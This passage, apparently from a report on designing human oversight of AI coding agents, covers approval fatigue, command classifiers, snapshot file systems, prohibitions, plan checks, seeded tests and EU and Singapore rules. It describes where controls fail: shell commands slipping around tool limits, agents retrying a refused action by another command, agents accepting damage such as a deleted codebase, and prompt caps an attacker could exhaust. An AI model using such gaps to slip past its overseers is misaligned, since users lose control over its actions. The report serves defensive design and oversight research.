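The analysts were synthetic too, and a formula determined their mistakes. The results show that the method can exploit predictable differences between reviewers, but they don't show that real analysts are predictable enough for it to work.

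An earlier test on the same base data was less encouraging. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) created 50 synthetic analysts and tested a simple rule that refused the riskiest 5% of applications, gave the next riskiest to analysts at random until their quotas were full, and approved the rest. With the full mix of analysts, this rule had a loss of about 755, compared with about 780 for two methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes and 918 for software alone. The prediction methods did better with some less varied teams. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too little fraud to predict analysts' mistakes well.

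Agent approvals provide even less data for learning which harmful commands a user will miss. DeCCaF had about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, 2,900 permission prompts contain about three harmful commands, which is far too few to learn from.

A designer can still apply the principle behind DeCCaF, which is to use people where they add the most to what software would do alone. Ignoring the costs in the review-band formula, the value of a review is roughly:

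chance that the action is harmful and software would allow it × chance that the user catches it × damage prevented

An obviously malicious download is very risky, but human review adds little if software will block it anyway. Asking the user to review the deletion of shared branches they never mentioned could be a much better use of their attention, because they know whether their request was meant to include those branches.

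### Designs that shorten the queue

**Automatic approval of reversible actions** removes many prompts at little risk. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It takes a snapshot after each command so the agent can undo mistakes, and it asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about as often.

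In 11 other tasks, an ordinary-looking command damaged the project. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, for example when a deployment script deleted the source code. The user could still reject the changes in all three.

Leaving review until the end makes it larger, and a tired user may skim it. Restoring a snapshot also can't recall an email or a leaked password. Undo works only if somebody notices the damage, and users noticed late or never in about 18% of the incidents and attacks for which Zhong and colleagues could determine this.

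It makes sense to have a classifier screen commands first and a person review the ones it blocks, because Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did in the company's experiment. But the user shouldn't be able to dismiss a block as easily as an ordinary prompt. The testers approved most of the commands that the classifier blocked, so if their answers had been final, the two together would have stopped only 13% of the dangerous commands.

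People would probably look harder at a command marked as blocked, but it is still safer for the agent to try another route first, and for the user to write down what they are permitting before the software lifts a block. Even with this design, nobody checks the commands the classifier allows, which in that experiment included 11% of the dangerous ones.

Absolute prohibitions need no attention from a reviewer and work as well on the 400th action as on the first. They are more reliable when they restrict access to a folder or account than when they ban certain commands. Zhong and colleagues point out that a ban on deletion would have to cover `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other commands and functions. In 77 of their 290 reports, shell commands offered a way around limits on the agent's other tools.

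Prohibitions can also block legitimate work. Google's Gemini agent completed only 75% of the routine tasks, mostly because its built-in policy barred it from files outside the project. Users may be reluctant to set firm limits, since Yan's participants chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules. An employer or the maker of the tool may therefore need to supply a short list of prohibitions.

A cap on prompts per session follows from Turan's model, but nobody seems to have tested one on real users. If the agent carries on without approval after the cap, an attacker only has to trigger enough prompts to reach it. U.S. Bank's alert caps had a similar flaw, because suspicious activity beyond them went unexamined. It would be safer to let the agent continue with reversible work and hold everything else until the user has rested or a colleague is free, although this would cause delays.

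### Designs that get more from each review

**Asking about plans** lets users object where they have the most to say, and Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studies the related question of how often an agent should stop for its user to check the work so far. Frequent checks waste time, but a late check means redoing more work after a mistake.

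In a simplified version of this trade-off, a check takes c seconds, redoing a step takes s seconds, and each step goes wrong with probability e. The user loses the least time by checking about every √(2c / (es)) steps. With a 20-second check, 30-second steps and a 2% error rate, the best interval is about eight steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the interval rises to about 16.

Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents both with checks along the way and with a single check at the end. Checks along the way cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The time saved is probably smaller with today's more reliable agents, and the experiment didn't measure how many dangerous actions people stopped. Irreversible steps still need their own check, because the agent may depart from an approved plan or read hostile text later.

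**Showing effects instead of commands** has the best evidence that it helps people judge requests, but it slows them down. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the prompt that summarized the combined effect had the highest catch rate, but decisions took twice as long as with a short description. Scores on a test of how well people understood the requests rose from 57% to 82%, and reported workload rose from 27 to 43 on a 100-point scale.

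In ten minutes, a reviewer with a queue like theirs could judge about 37 short descriptions and catch eight unsafe requests, or judge 18 detailed prompts and catch seven. Detailed prompts are therefore most useful once other measures have made the queue short enough to review in full.

A system can also use the facts behind such a prompt to block actions automatically. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from detected 89% of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the success rate of attacks on one agent fell from 43% to 5%. A person relying on its summaries would get no warning of the violations it missed.

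**Requiring an independent reviewer for irreversible actions** has only indirect support. Mitchell and colleagues recommend oversight by someone who doesn't benefit from approval, but Anthropic's testers had no stake in the code and still missed most of the dangerous commands. If a user and a colleague each catch 60% of harmful actions independently, together they catch 84%. But if each catches 60% because half of the harmful actions are obvious to everyone and each independently catches a fifth of the rest, together they catch only 68%. Finding a colleague also takes time. The colleague doesn't know what the user asked for, so the approval prompt should include the user's original instructions.

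### An example with 400 actions and 20 judgements

Suppose an agent proposes 400 actions a day and its user can judge 20 things carefully. Answering 400 prompts at 15 seconds each would take 100 minutes, while making 20 judgements at 90 seconds each would take 30 minutes. The figures below are made up, although four irreversible actions out of 400 (1%) is close to Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%.

| Kind of action | Actions | What happens | User's judgements |
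|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible work inside the project | 310 | Runs at once, with snapshots | 2 reviews of the combined changes |
| Prohibited, such as reading stored passwords | 6 | Software refuses | 0 |
| Irreversible, such as deleting live data | 4 | Waits for the user, and for a colleague if the loss could be large | 4 |
| Everything else | 80 | A classifier allows 78 and blocks two; the agent finds another route for one and asks about the other | 1 |

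The user has 13 judgements left and uses five on plans for the day's main tasks. Another five go to actions picked at random from the 388 that ran without individual approval. The last three are seeded tests, two harmful and one harmless. If there are more irreversible actions than expected that day, they replace the random checks, and any beyond the limit of 20 wait until the next day.

The random checks work like below-threshold testing. Over three months of 20 working days each, the user checks 300 actions. If none is bad, the true rate of bad actions is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the user would recognise a bad one.

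The seeded tests, which never run, measure the catch rate. After a month, the user has seen 40 harmful tests. If they caught 24, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. After three months, the estimate would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. If the user does worse on tests late in the day, 20 judgements a day is too many.

The log should record each action exactly, what it changed, and which rule or model allowed it. For each reviewer's judgement, it should also record what the prompt showed, the answer and the time taken. Turan suggests that software could learn from such a log which actions a reviewer always approves. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A safer policy is to stop reviewing a type of action only after separate checks have found it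 harmless, and to let the exemption expire when the task ends.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible, and that users be able to refuse either a single action or the whole approach. If users can refuse only the single action, the agent may try the same thing with a different command.

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions on each of 250 working days a year, and one in 1,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful actions a year. A user who had to approve every action would stop about 14 of them at the testers' 13.6% catch rate. Now suppose the new design blocks ten of the 100 as prohibited, asks the user about ten that are irreversible, sends 40 to the classifier and lets 40 reversible ones run. If the classifier catches 80% and the user catches 60%, about what Yan's participants managed with 18 prompts, the design stops 48, all but six of them through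 software. The user can undo the 40 reversible actions if they notice them, and the other 12 get through. If the user catches only 20% of the irreversible actions, eight of those ten get through instead of four, so the tests should concentrate on that kind of action.

### What the law asks for

Under the EU AI Act, people must be able to override and stop high-risk systems, but they do not have to approve every action. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. In one case, remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

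The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a recent amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under these duties, unlike most coding agents.

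Singapore's voluntary framework for agents comes closer to budgeting reviewers' attention. It recommends that organisations define points that need human approval, such as high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Neither the framework nor the EU Act sets a minimum catch rate, so an organisation would have to decide how well its reviewers need to perform. Results from testing reviewers would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a record of 400 approvals a day.
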